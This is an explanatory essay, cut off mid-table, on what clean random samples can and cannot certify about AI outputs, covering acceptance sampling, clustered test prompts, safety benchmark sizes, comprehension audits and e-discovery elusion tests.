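# When random sampling cannot certify the quality of AI outputs

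## What a random sample proves, and what it assumes

Sampling inspection means judging a large set of items from a small part of it. An inspector draws a few items at random, examines them closely, and infers how many of the rest are defective. Manufacturers have worked this way for about a century. The method now matters for artificial intelligence because language models produce text and code faster than people can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

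Suppose an electricity company has a language model write 100,000 letters to its customers, too many for anyone to read. A reviewer numbers the letters, uses a random number generator to pick 300, reads those and finds no errors. The 100,000 letters are the population, the complete set of outputs the company wants to make a claim about. The numbered list the reviewer draws from is the sampling frame. Every set of 300 letters on that list had the same chance of being picked, so the 300 are a simple random sample. They are also a clean sample, because the reviewer found no errors in them. What can the company claim about the 99,700 letters nobody has read?

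### From a clean sample to a limit

Let p be the share of letters that are wrong. The first letter drawn is then acceptable with probability 1 − p, and so, very nearly, is each letter after it. The chance that all n letters in the sample are acceptable is therefore

(1 − p)^n

With 1% of the letters wrong and 300 drawn, this comes to 0.99^300, or about 5%. An archive with 1,000 bad letters would therefore give a clean sample about one time in twenty, and a worse archive would do so less often. After a clean sample, statisticians rule out every error rate that would have given one less than 5% of the time. They can then say that the archive is "at most about 1% wrong, at 95% confidence". A certificate is a statement of this form, with a named population, a limit on its error rate and a confidence level.

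Even with this certificate, a company that found no errors in its sample may have sent 1,000 wrong letters, which is 1% of the 100,000 in the archive. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not the probability that this archive is good. If a reviewer applied the procedure to many archives, each with slightly more than 1% of its letters wrong, about one in twenty would pass by chance.

For samples of more than about 30, the limit is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of keyhole operations.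 A hundred operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate as high as 3%.

The formula (1 − p)^n treats each draw as if the reviewer had put the previous letter back. Nobody reads the same letter twice, so the exact calculation counts samples instead. If D of the N letters are bad, the chance of missing all of them is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top line counts the samples with no bad letter in them and the bottom line counts all possible samples. This is the hypergeometric distribution for the case of zero errors. For 300 letters out of 100,000 the chance is a hair above 5% when D is 992 and falls below 5% at 993, so the exact limit is 992 bad letters. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise the exact version, above all where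 the sample is more than a tenth of the batch. They also use two-sided intervals, which spend half of the permitted 5% on a lower limit. By that convention the same clean sample gives an upper limit of about 1,220 letters, and anyone who compares two certificates should check which convention each one follows.

The size of the archive barely affects the limit. A clean sample of 300 from ten million letters gives a limit of 0.99%. The same sample from an archive of only 1,000 letters, nearly a third of the total, gives 0.8%, or eight letters. A stricter limit requires a much larger sample. For the archive of 100,000 letters, the reviewer must read about 3,000 to bring the limit down to 0.1%, about 24,000 to bring it down to ten bad letters in the whole archive, and 95,000 to exclude even a single bad letter at 95% confidence.

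People also tend to use the limit in further calculations as if it were a best guess. The company would make this mistake if it set aside compensation for 992 customers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet occurred in the data, an upper 95% bound chosen out of caution may backfire if it is used for a prediction or a decision. The alternative is to start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates that a person holds before seeing the sample, and update it with the sample. When the sample contains no errors, the result depends heavily on the prior. If the company begins by treating all error rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it should expect about 330 bad letters after the clean sample. If it begins with Jeffreys's prior, another standard way to express ignorance, it should expect about 166. The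 paper recommends putting real information into the prior, such as the error rate of last year's letters, and reporting the whole resulting distribution. That seems right for budgeting. The limit has an advantage for a certificate that a sceptical outsider has to accept, because people don't have to agree on a prior to use it.

### Accepting and rejecting batches

Often the company needs a rule for deciding whether to post the letters, not an estimate of the error rate. Acceptance sampling provides such rules. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, its main purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate the lot's quality. A lot is a batch that a producer offers for inspection at one time.

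Acceptance sampling predates the Second World War, where NIST places its first application. The US military was testing bullets, and firing every one would have left none to ship. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, credits the origin of acceptance sampling plans to Harold Dodge, who worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) presented a way to judge separate lots with the least inspection expense, and *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) dates the method's central concept to 1924.

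That concept is the consumer's risk, the chance that a sampling plan (a sample size and a permitted number of defects) accepts a lot whose quality is only just intolerable. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a lot whose quality is normal for the producer. In one example, Dodge and Romig use lots of 1,000 pieces, set the intolerable level at 3% defective and the consumer's risk at 10%, and assume that the factory's normal output is 0.45% defective. If a lot fails, someone inspects every remaining piece.

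| Pieces in the sample | Defects allowed | Chance of failing a normal lot | Average number of pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

All five plans protect the consumer equally well. The plan in the first row, which requires a sample with no defects, is the most wasteful, although it looks the strictest. It rejects more than a quarter of ordinary lots. The same problem arises with the letters. If the company posts an archive only when it reads 300 letters and finds none bad, it will reject an archive with 200 bad letters 45% of the time, even though that is only a fifth of the level it worries about.

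Klie and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Apple, applied these plans to data annotation, the labelling of examples used to train and test AI models. Annotation projects usually check a small subset of annotations without justifying its size. If the true error rate is 5%, checking 100 annotations leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. In the strictest set-up, the plan must accept a batch of 1,000 annotations at least 99% of the time if 1% are wrong, and at most 10% of the time if 3% are wrong. To meet these requirements, the reviewer inspects 428 annotations and accepts the batch if no more than eight are wrong. In the plan that needs the fewest inspections, the reviewer checks one annotation at a time and stops once the error count is enough to accept or reject the batch. A comparably strict confidence interval takes around twice as many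 inspections as this plan.

They then simulated inspections of two well-known datasets whose error counts earlier researchers had established. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences with the names marked, 6.4% of the sentences contain a wrong label, and almost every simulated inspection rejected the dataset. The IMDB film reviews have an error rate of 2%, which lies between the strict plan's two thresholds, and the verdicts were mixed. Such plans separate good batches from bad ones but offer little guidance on the batches in between.

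The consumer's risk is the chance that the plan passes a batch of a given bad quality. The paper wrongly describes it as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level. The share of accepted batches that are good also depends on the quality of the batches supplied. If a supplier sends only bad batches, every accepted batch is bad, however small the consumer's risk.

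### The draw is random, the errors need not be

Errors in machine-written text are seldom spread evenly. Suppose that all 1,000 bad letters in the archive contain the same faulty paragraph about late fees. People often think the formula no longer applies in this case, because it multiplies probabilities as if each letter had gone wrong independently.

The limit on the archive's average error rate holds for any arrangement of the errors, including one that an adversary chose, provided that the adversary could not foresee or influence the draw. The letters already exist and each is right or wrong, so the only randomness is in which 300 numbers the generator picks. If 1,000 of the 100,000 letters are bad, C(99,000, 300) of the possible samples miss all of them, wherever they are in the archive. The chance of a clean sample is therefore 4.9% whether the bad letters are scattered or sit in one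 unbroken row.

Even statisticians often misstate what random sampling assumes. In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus rejects a review article's claim that simple random sampling assumes an "independent and identically distributed" population. Independence is a property of quantities that a random process generates, and a fixed population involves no such process. Brus, who teaches soil sampling, asks his students whether two measurements of soil carbon taken 20 centimetres apart are correlated. Most say yes, but the question has no answer until someone specifies what is to be repeated. In design-based inference, the statistician imagines drawing repeated samples from a fixed population, whereas in model-based inference the sample stays fixed and a model is imagined to generate the population repeatedly.

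Brus drew two points at random from a single map with a strong spatial pattern, repeated this 1,000 times, and found no correlation between the paired values. He then fixed two points 10 metres apart, generated 1,000 new maps from the same model, and found that the values at those points were correlated. A reviewer who draws letters by random number from a finished archive is in the same situation as the first experiment.

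The arrangement of the errors matters once the reviewer draws letters in groups. Suppose the company used 100 templates for 1,000 letters each, and one template is faulty. A reviewer who picks ten templates at random and reads 30 letters from each still reads 300 letters, but misses the faulty template 90% of the time. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate from the grouped sample divided by its variance from a simple random sample of the same size.

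Klie and colleagues state that their method assumes independent errors, but also that the annotators' chance of error doesn't affect the sampling, because inspection comes after the annotations exist. The second statement is the right one for a simple random sample. Their advice to draw whole sentences rather than the marked names inside them is sound for another reason. A reviewer who draws sentences but counts every name in them as a separate draw has sampled the names in clusters. If the reviewer treats each sentence as one unit, the units counted are the ones that were randomly drawn.

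### What the certificate needs

If the errors can fall anywhere among the letters, the conclusion depends entirely on how the letters were listed, how the sample was drawn and read, and how the claim is worded.

The list must be complete. If a second mail system sent 4,000 of the letters without logging them, those letters had no chance of selection, and the 300 clean readings are no evidence about them. The company can certify only the 96,000 letters on its list and should say so. Brus gives the general condition that every unit in the population must have a positive probability of entering the sample, and that the statistician must know that probability for the units selected.

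The sample must be drawn at random. In their 1941 tables, Dodge and Romig describe numbered chips, one for each piece of product, that someone mixes thoroughly in a bowl before withdrawing a handful. The first 300 letters of the day are not a random sample, and neither are 300 that caught a reviewer's eye. Klie and colleagues point out that software that hunts for likely annotation errors is useful for finding them but gives a poor estimate of how many there are, because it picks a biased sample. Repeated sampling can also mislead. If 1% of the letters are wrong and the company keeps drawing fresh samples of 300, it has an even chance of getting one with no errors within 14 tries. The plan must account for the number of looks from the start, as it does in double sampling, where Dodge and Romig fix in advance which results call for a second sample, and in the sequential audits that some election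 officials conduct.

The inspector, the person or program that classifies each sampled letter, must classify it correctly. Dodge and Romig assume that inspection "never overlooks a defect". If the inspector notices only half of the bad letters, the limit doubles to about 2%.

The claim also has to be about the average of this archive. Suppose that 2,000 of the letters are in Welsh. The sample will contain about six of them, and the archive-wide limit of 992 bad letters would allow nearly half of the Welsh ones to be bad. Six clean Welsh letters alone support only the claim that fewer than 40% of the Welsh letters are bad. The Welsh letters are a stratum, a part of the population that the company can define in advance. When the quality of a lot is uneven, Dodge and Romig recommend drawing a random subsample from each stratum in proportion to its size. That makes the sample representative,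 but a sample of 300 would still include only six Welsh letters. To certify the Welsh letters at about 1%, the reviewer has to read about 265 of them, almost as many as for the entire archive.

A random sample is even less likely to catch a single worst case. If exactly one of 100,000 letters tells a customer that a live cable is safe to touch, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Dodge and Romig intended their tables for situations where nobody needs assurance about each individual piece, and they warned that vital characteristics may call for inspecting every piece where that is feasible.

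The claim also doesn't cover next month's letters, even if the same model writes them. Brus distinguishes the mean of a population from the mean of the process that generated it, and illustrates the difference with a simulated population of 100 units. When he increased the sample to all 100, the uncertainty about the population's mean fell to zero, but the variance of the estimate of the process's mean fell only to 0.051, because another run of the same process would have produced a different population. Similarly, the company could read all 100,000 of its letters and still be unsure about the next 100,000. Dependence between errors does matter for claims about the process. By Brus's formula, 300 letters whose errors have an average correlation of 0.01 carry as much information as 75 independent ones. All of this assumes that the process stays the same. Dodge and Romig wanted each lot to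 consist of pieces made under the same essential conditions, and a new model version or a rewritten prompt would change those conditions.

### Audits of what researchers understand

Some proposals now apply sampling to the development of AI itself. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to address the worry that, as AI systems do more of the research at AI companies, the people responsible may approve work they no longer understand. An independent auditor would select a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and question the people who directed it. They would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from an AI system, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, called at too short notice for them to catch up on what they had missed. The auditor would then grade their understanding as a pass, a conditional pass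 or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the contribution until the team had remedied the gap. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI with such a requirement, so there are no results yet.

Auditors could examine at most a small part of the work, and the proposal includes a table of how many audits it takes to find at least one failure.

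| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of detection | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers come from solving the clean-sample formula for n. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the probability that 17 random audits all pass is 0.75^17, or just under 1%. Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits a modest quarterly budget. So few are enough because they aim to detect a large problem, a systematic loss of understanding. At a failure rate of 5%, the same 17 audits would find nothing 42% of the time. Seventeen passes in a row establish at 95% confidence only that fewer than about 16% of contributions would fail.

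Bodkin and colleagues state two assumptions for the table: that auditors select contributions at random, without using signs of risk, and that failures are independent among the contributions audited. The second is stronger than a claim about one quarter's work requires. Suppose a laboratory completes 60 contributions in a quarter, and the 15 that would fail all come from a single overstretched team. Seventeen audits drawn at random would miss all 15 about three times in a thousand, slightly better than the table's figure, because the auditors never examine the same contribution twice. Independence would matter if the auditors selected teams and audited several contributions from each, or if the laboratory wanted to extend the result to later quarters.

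The table assumes random selection, but Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have wide discretion. Auditors could choose work for its importance or novelty, or because automated measures suggest that no human looked at it closely, and could drop a candidate after preparation if the evidence of understanding is good. Bodkin and colleagues expect, plausibly, that when failure rates are low these cues will find problems sooner than random selection would. But the table does not apply to audits chosen this way, and a run of passes among them puts no limit on the failure rate elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues therefore ask auditors to choose a portion of the audits at random or by stratified sampling, and forbid them to drop any selected this way. Only the random audits can support a certificate, and the proposal does not specify how many of the 17 would be random.

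## Test suites built from prompt templates

Before a company releases a language model, its testers usually run the model on a test suite, a fixed collection of prompts, and count the bad answers. Writing thousands of prompts by hand takes a long time, so test writers often fill in templates, which are sentences with gaps, such as "A customer in [town] asks why her bill rose by [amount]". Ten towns and three amounts turn this template into 30 prompts. How a model interprets the sentence will probably determine whether it gets most of the 30 right or wrong. The 30 answers therefore form a cluster, a group of outputs that tend to be right or wrong together because they share a cause.

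Like the electricity company's faulty letter template, a prompt template can make every output produced from it fail. If 1% of templates make the model fail every time and the rest never do, a tester who reads 30 outputs from each of ten randomly drawn templates misses the problem about 90% of the time (0.99^10), compared with 5% if a template is drawn at random for each of the 300 outputs. Reading more than one output per template adds no information here, because all 30 pass or fail together.

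### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Most real templates fall somewhere between failing always and failing never. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how alike the outputs within a cluster are. For answers that are either right or wrong,

ρ = (variance of the error rate between templates) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the average error rate and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single answer. If every template has the same error rate, ρ is 0. If each template fails always or never, ρ is 1.

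The design effect follows from counting pairs. If n outputs are independent, the variance of the number of errors is n × p(1 − p). Clustering adds a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p) between each output and every other output in its cluster. In clusters of m outputs, each one has m − 1 such partners, so the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs needed to estimate the error rate with the same precision. For the ten all-or-nothing templates, m is 30 and ρ is 1, so the 300 outputs have an effective sample size of 10. Even weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. If ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.9 and the effective sample size is about 77.

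*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides a fairly mild example. Żatuchin, who works for the company Rankfor.AI, asked four models to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers, and recorded whether each answer named a person. Each model answered each of the 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers in clusters of 20. The correlation within clusters was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90 and the effective sample size was 407. On nine prompts that existed in both English and a local language, the models named someone in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language answers. Even this gap was not significant at the 5% level after correcting for clustering.

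### A benchmark built from 118 rules

A much larger correction appears in *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for industrial maintenance. It starts from 118 rules that engineers wrote for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Each rule lists sensor readings that indicate a fault and the checks a technician should then make. A program expanded each rule into the combinations of readings that would trigger it, then added standard wording and some wrong answers to make multiple-choice questions. Of the 6,690 questions it produced, 5,180 ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule.

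If a model had the same 75% chance of success on every question, its accuracy would vary between rules by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation averaged 22 points across 30 models. De Silva and colleagues report a mean intraclass correlation of 0.896, a design effect of about 40, and an effective sample size of 127 to 133, little more than the number of rules. By this calculation, the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy widens from 1.2 points either way to 7.5.

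The reported correlation is almost certainly too high. At 0.9, a model's answers for nearly every rule would be all right or all wrong, but only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model were like this. A standard deviation of 22 points is a variance of about 0.05, and a single answer at 75% accuracy has a variance of 0.19. These figures put ρ at about 0.2 to 0.25 and the design effect near 10. De Silva and colleagues also computed intervals directly from the accuracy on each rule. These were 3.2 times as wide as the uncorrected ones, which also implies a design effect of about 10, because width grows with its square root. Perhaps the figure of 0.896 describes the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which is high even when single answers are only loosely related. With a design effect of 10, the effective sample would be about 500 and the margin about 4 points.

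A margin of 4 points is still far too wide to rank the three leading models, which scored within one point of each other on the benchmark's main measure. In a comparison of the top two, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.15 when questions were the unit of analysis and 0.51 when rules were. Neither is significant, so the clustering does not change the conclusion for this pair. It matters more for the benchmark's Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head wins, as in chess, and seemed to give Claude Opus 4.6 a distinct lead. De Silva and colleagues discount that lead because the intervals around the ratings came from resampling questions, not rules.

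One of their experiments suggests why the answers cluster. They reversed the comparisons in the questions, changing "above 80 degrees" to "below 80 degrees", so that the original answer no longer followed. They also added "None of the above" as an option, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63% of the time. A model that recognises a rule by its general shape will tend to get all its variations right or all of them wrong.

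### Eight files reviewed three times

Repeated runs create clusters too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, September 2026) describes a test of AI code review on eight files with planted defects. Each review set-up examined every file three times, making 24 attempts. One two-pass set-up found the defect in 22 attempts, against 14 for a single-pass version. Another two-pass set-up found it in 18, against 9 for an outside tool. If all 24 attempts are independent, the p-values are 0.017 and 0.019, both below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

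The runs were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up, all three runs found the defect or all three missed it. Kwon therefore redid the test with the file as the unit. If two set-ups are equally good, the difference between them on any file could as easily have gone the other way. Kwon went through all 256 ways of keeping or reversing the eight differences and counted how many gave a total at least as extreme as the real one. The p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109. In the first comparison, the set-ups differed on only five files, and the same set-up did better on all five. The probability of this kind of one-sided result by chance is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is the lowest p-value the test can give when only five files differ.

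The study had other weaknesses besides clustering. Kwon made four comparisons, and the standard adjustment for this raises both original p-values to 0.068, even if the attempts count as independent. Two set-ups that received identical prompts for their first pass found the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 attempts, so chance differences between runs were large. Kwon concludes that the study was too small to detect an effect, not that no effect exists. A better study would need 12 to 25 files by Kwon's estimate, because more runs on the same eight would add little.

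### When the correction applies

Whether testers need the correction depends on what they want to claim. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) discusses programs that sort texts, where each author contributes several texts. If researchers will use the program on new authors, the authors in the test are a sample, and the margin of error has to account for their small number. If the program will only ever process texts by these same authors, how it performs on each author's texts is part of what the researchers want to measure.

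How to treat templates also depends on whether they are the only ones that matter. Suppose the electricity company has ten letter templates and will never use another. A reviewer who reads 30 letters from each can't miss a template that always fails. The templates are then strata, and a sample spread across all of them is usually more precise than a simple random sample of the same size. If the ten templates instead stand in for those that staff will write next year, they are a sample of ten templates. For DiagnosticIQ, a model's accuracy on the existing questions needs no margin of error, because the model answered every one. The margin applies to conclusions about rules that aren't in the benchmark. A simple random sample from a finished archive, like the 300 letters, needs no correction.

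The correction is also negligible when prompts rarely share a cluster. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models their own questions and vote for the better answer, many different people write the prompts. If prompts average 1.1 votes each, and votes on the same prompt agree strongly (ρ = 0.9), the design effect is only about 1.09 and the error bars grow by about 4%. Groups of similar prompts, or many votes from one person, could increase the design effect further.

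Small differences between models are a much bigger obstacle there. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that if people prefer one model 56% of the time, about 730 votes are needed for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, 17.6% were within ten points of an even split. These calculations treat votes as independent, and Lee describes them as a best case.

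### What safety suites can detect

Safety testers often look for behaviour that should almost never occur, and they hope to find no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the clean-sample formula to eight suites of up to 2,100 prompts. The table gives the probability of seeing no harmful answers from a model at several true harm rates.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
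|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | near 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result, with no failures, is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. But if the true rate is 0.1%, the model will get a clean result more often than not. A suite would need about 3,000 prompts to bring the probability of a clean result below 5% at that rate, and about 30,000 if the rate were 0.01%.

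Kaur also asks how much a clean result helps to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it helps very little. Comparing two models is even harder. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. None of the eight suites is that large.

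The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, and Kaur uses only the size of each suite. The largest of the eight, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that measure whether a model refuses too much. Kaur acknowledges that neither measures how often a model produces harmful text. For suites that do, the columns for 250 and 520 prompts are more relevant.

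### A clean result from clustered prompts

Kaur's table assumes that prompts are independent, but test writers produce many of them from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4. Kaur advises against dividing the number of prompts by the design effect and using the result, called the effective sample size, in the clean-sample formula or in an exact binomial interval, which generalizes that formula to any number of errors. The exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size only describes variance.

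The error can be large. Take ten templates with 30 outputs each, an average error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is 77, and 0.99^77 gives a 46% chance of a clean sample. The true chance depends on how the failures are spread over the templates:

| Spread of the failures | Correlation | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| Every template fails 1% of the time | 0 | 5% |
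| One template in 1,000 always fails, the rest fail 0.9% of the time | 0.1 | 7% |
| Failure rates follow a beta distribution | 0.1 | 26% |
| About 9% of templates fail 11% of the time, the rest never | 0.1 | 39% |
| 1% of templates always fail, the rest never | 1 | 90% |

The three middle rows have the same average error rate and the same correlation, and 7% and 39% are the lowest and highest values possible for that combination. The shortcut gives 46%, which is outside that range. Here it understates how informative the clean sample is, but with larger clusters it can overstate it.

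Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which produced the third row. It assumes that each template has its own failure rate, that these rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and that the outputs from one template then fail independently at its rate. The chance that all m outputs from one template are acceptable is the product of

(b + i) / (a + b + i) for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

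where a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1). For ten templates, this result is raised to the tenth power. The model is more defensible than the shortcut, but it still assumes one particular spread, and the fourth row is a reminder that reality could be less favourable.

A clean sample also contains no information about ρ, because without errors there is no variation between or within templates. Testers have to take the correlation from earlier tests or assume an upper limit. If they have no basis for either, they can count templates instead of outputs. Ten clean templates, drawn at random, show at 95% confidence that the average error rate is below 26%, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. This limit holds however the failures are spread. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean templates, and one output from each is enough.

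Approximate intervals based on effective sample sizes work when errors are reasonably common. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy and a correlation of about 0.1, tested on 20 people with about 30 texts each. The intervals contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time, slightly short of the intended 95%, because 20 people give only a rough idea of how much people differ. Anglin corrects for this by shrinking the effective sample size further, by a factor that depends on the number of clusters (here, people), which raised coverage to 94.7%. With ten clusters, the factor is about 0.75. The simulation did not cover errors as rare as those in safety testing.

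Some published results don't state clearly what the testers counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card (a public report on a model's behaviour) for Claude 2. It described a test with 328 prompts, in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. This is an informative estimate of the share of prompts that produced such a response, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the testers had sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses. The card did not give the number, so readers could not calculate the rate per response or the correlation between responses to the same prompt.

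### Test prompts and real traffic

Correcting for clustering cannot fix a test whose prompts differ from those users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real conversations with chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the suites scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real queries. The sampling frame is the list of test prompts, so a clean result bounds the error rate only for the population that list represents. A model could pass and still fail on most real requests of a kind the suite almost never includes.

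The real queries came from ordinary use, but designers want a suite of harmful requests to resemble the messages of people who try to misuse the model. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such messages and would rather researchers build one than enlarge the existing suites.

### Clusters that nobody planned

Testers know which prompts share a template, but they usually don't know what else makes a model's errors occur together. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, looked for such causes by examining the errors. They collected between 50 and 500 of a model's outputs on a task, used a program such as a compiler to identify the bad ones, and had a second model write filters, which are short programs that recognise a recurring mistake. When the task was to write functions in MLIR, a specialised programming language, the top three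 filters caught 51.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's bad outputs. One of the model's recurring mistakes was calling an operation that does not exist.

The concentration varied widely across five models and four tasks, with the top three filters catching between 0% and 75.5% of bad outputs. On the MLIR task, filters caught 69.4% of the errors of the model they came from but only 24.4% of the errors of other models. All five models were small, open and no longer new, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. A shared type of mistake also does not prove a high correlation within templates, because the same invented operation can appear in answers to very different prompts. The results do show that a few causes can account for a large share of a model's errors, and that testers cannot assume a new model will share the old one's weaknesses.

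A higher error rate in one group of questions, such as long questions or questions about tables, may be due to chance, especially if the tester picked the worst of dozens of groups. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS. The tester lists yes-or-no properties of the questions before seeing the errors and splits the questions into two halves. In the first half, the tester compares the error rates of questions with and without each property, then randomly shuffles the yes and no labels to see how large a gap can arise by chance. If a property's gap is unusually large compared with the shuffled gaps, the tester checks it in the second half, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

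In a test designed to have a known weakness, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions that required looking up a code in linked tables. It got 65% wrong when the search took three steps and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which were versions of this difference. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties tested. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an established statistical method, can select exactly the same patterns in all three cases, and it produced fewer false reports than JANUS in simulations with no real patterns.

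The two negative results are weak evidence that errors were evenly spread. Repantis and colleagues simulated samples of the same sizes with one real pattern, a difference in error rate between two groups. When the difference was 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the pattern less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points for a sample like the one from MuSiQue and 46 for one like that from LongBench v2. In all these tests, more than a third of the answers were wrong. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 150 would contain one or two errors, too few to show whether errors cluster.

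## Document review in litigation: a group of errors the sample misses

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents on the matters in dispute. A large company may hold millions of emails and files, and its lawyers have to find the relevant ones and hand them over. For more than a decade, lawyers have let software discard much of the collection unread, then drawn a random sample from the discards to show that the software missed little. Their experience shows that a sample can look clean even when the software has missed a group of relevant documents for a shared reason that nobody has identified.

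### How software sorts the documents

In continuous active learning, probably the most widely used method, lawyers first mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program called a classifier learns from these examples and scores the remaining documents. Reviewers read the highest-scoring ones, and the classifier learns from their decisions. This repeats until few relevant documents turn up. The remaining unread documents form the discard pile.

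A language model can instead work from a written description of what counts as relevant. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn narrowed its documents with 25 search strings and then reviewed them with Relativity aiR, a commercial tool built on a language model. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*, the tool made the final relevance decision on 204,444 documents without any training examples. People checked samples from each category it produced.

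### Elusion and recall

In an elusion test, a reviewer reads a random sample of the discard pile and counts the relevant documents in it. The elusion rate is the share of the pile that is relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. If the review found F relevant documents and discarded N documents with an elusion rate of e, then

recall = F / (F + eN)

Suppose the software discards 1,000,000 documents, and in an elusion test a reviewer reads 1,500 of them and finds none relevant. By the rule of three, up to about 0.2% of the discarded documents, or 2,000, may be relevant. If the review found 10,000 relevant documents, recall may be as low as 10,000/12,000, or 83%. If it found only 2,000, recall may be as low as 50% with the same elusion test result.

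Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, two specialists in document review at the University of Waterloo, warned in 2013 that a low elusion rate can mislead because it reflects the relevant documents that a review missed but not the ones it found. Favro quotes their warning in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* and mentions 2% as an example of a benchmark below which parties may agree to stop searching. In a discard pile of a million documents, a 2% elusion rate means 20,000 relevant documents were missed. A review that found 10,000 relevant documents would meet that benchmark with a recall of 33%.

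### One person's scanned files

Even after a clean sample, the pile could contain 2,000 relevant documents, and they could be anywhere in it. Suppose one executive worked on paper, and an assistant later scanned 2,000 pages so badly that the software could extract almost no text. Every page is relevant, and the classifier discards them all. The elusion rate for the pile is 0.2% and overall recall is 83%, but recall for this executive's scans is zero. If the executive was central to the dispute, these scans may be the most important documents in the case.

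If a stratum makes up a share w of the pile, the clean-sample formula gives the chance that a random sample of n documents includes nothing from it, (1 − w)^n. For a sample of 1,500 from the million discards, the results are:

| Documents in the stratum | Share of the pile | Chance that the sample includes none |
|---|---|---|
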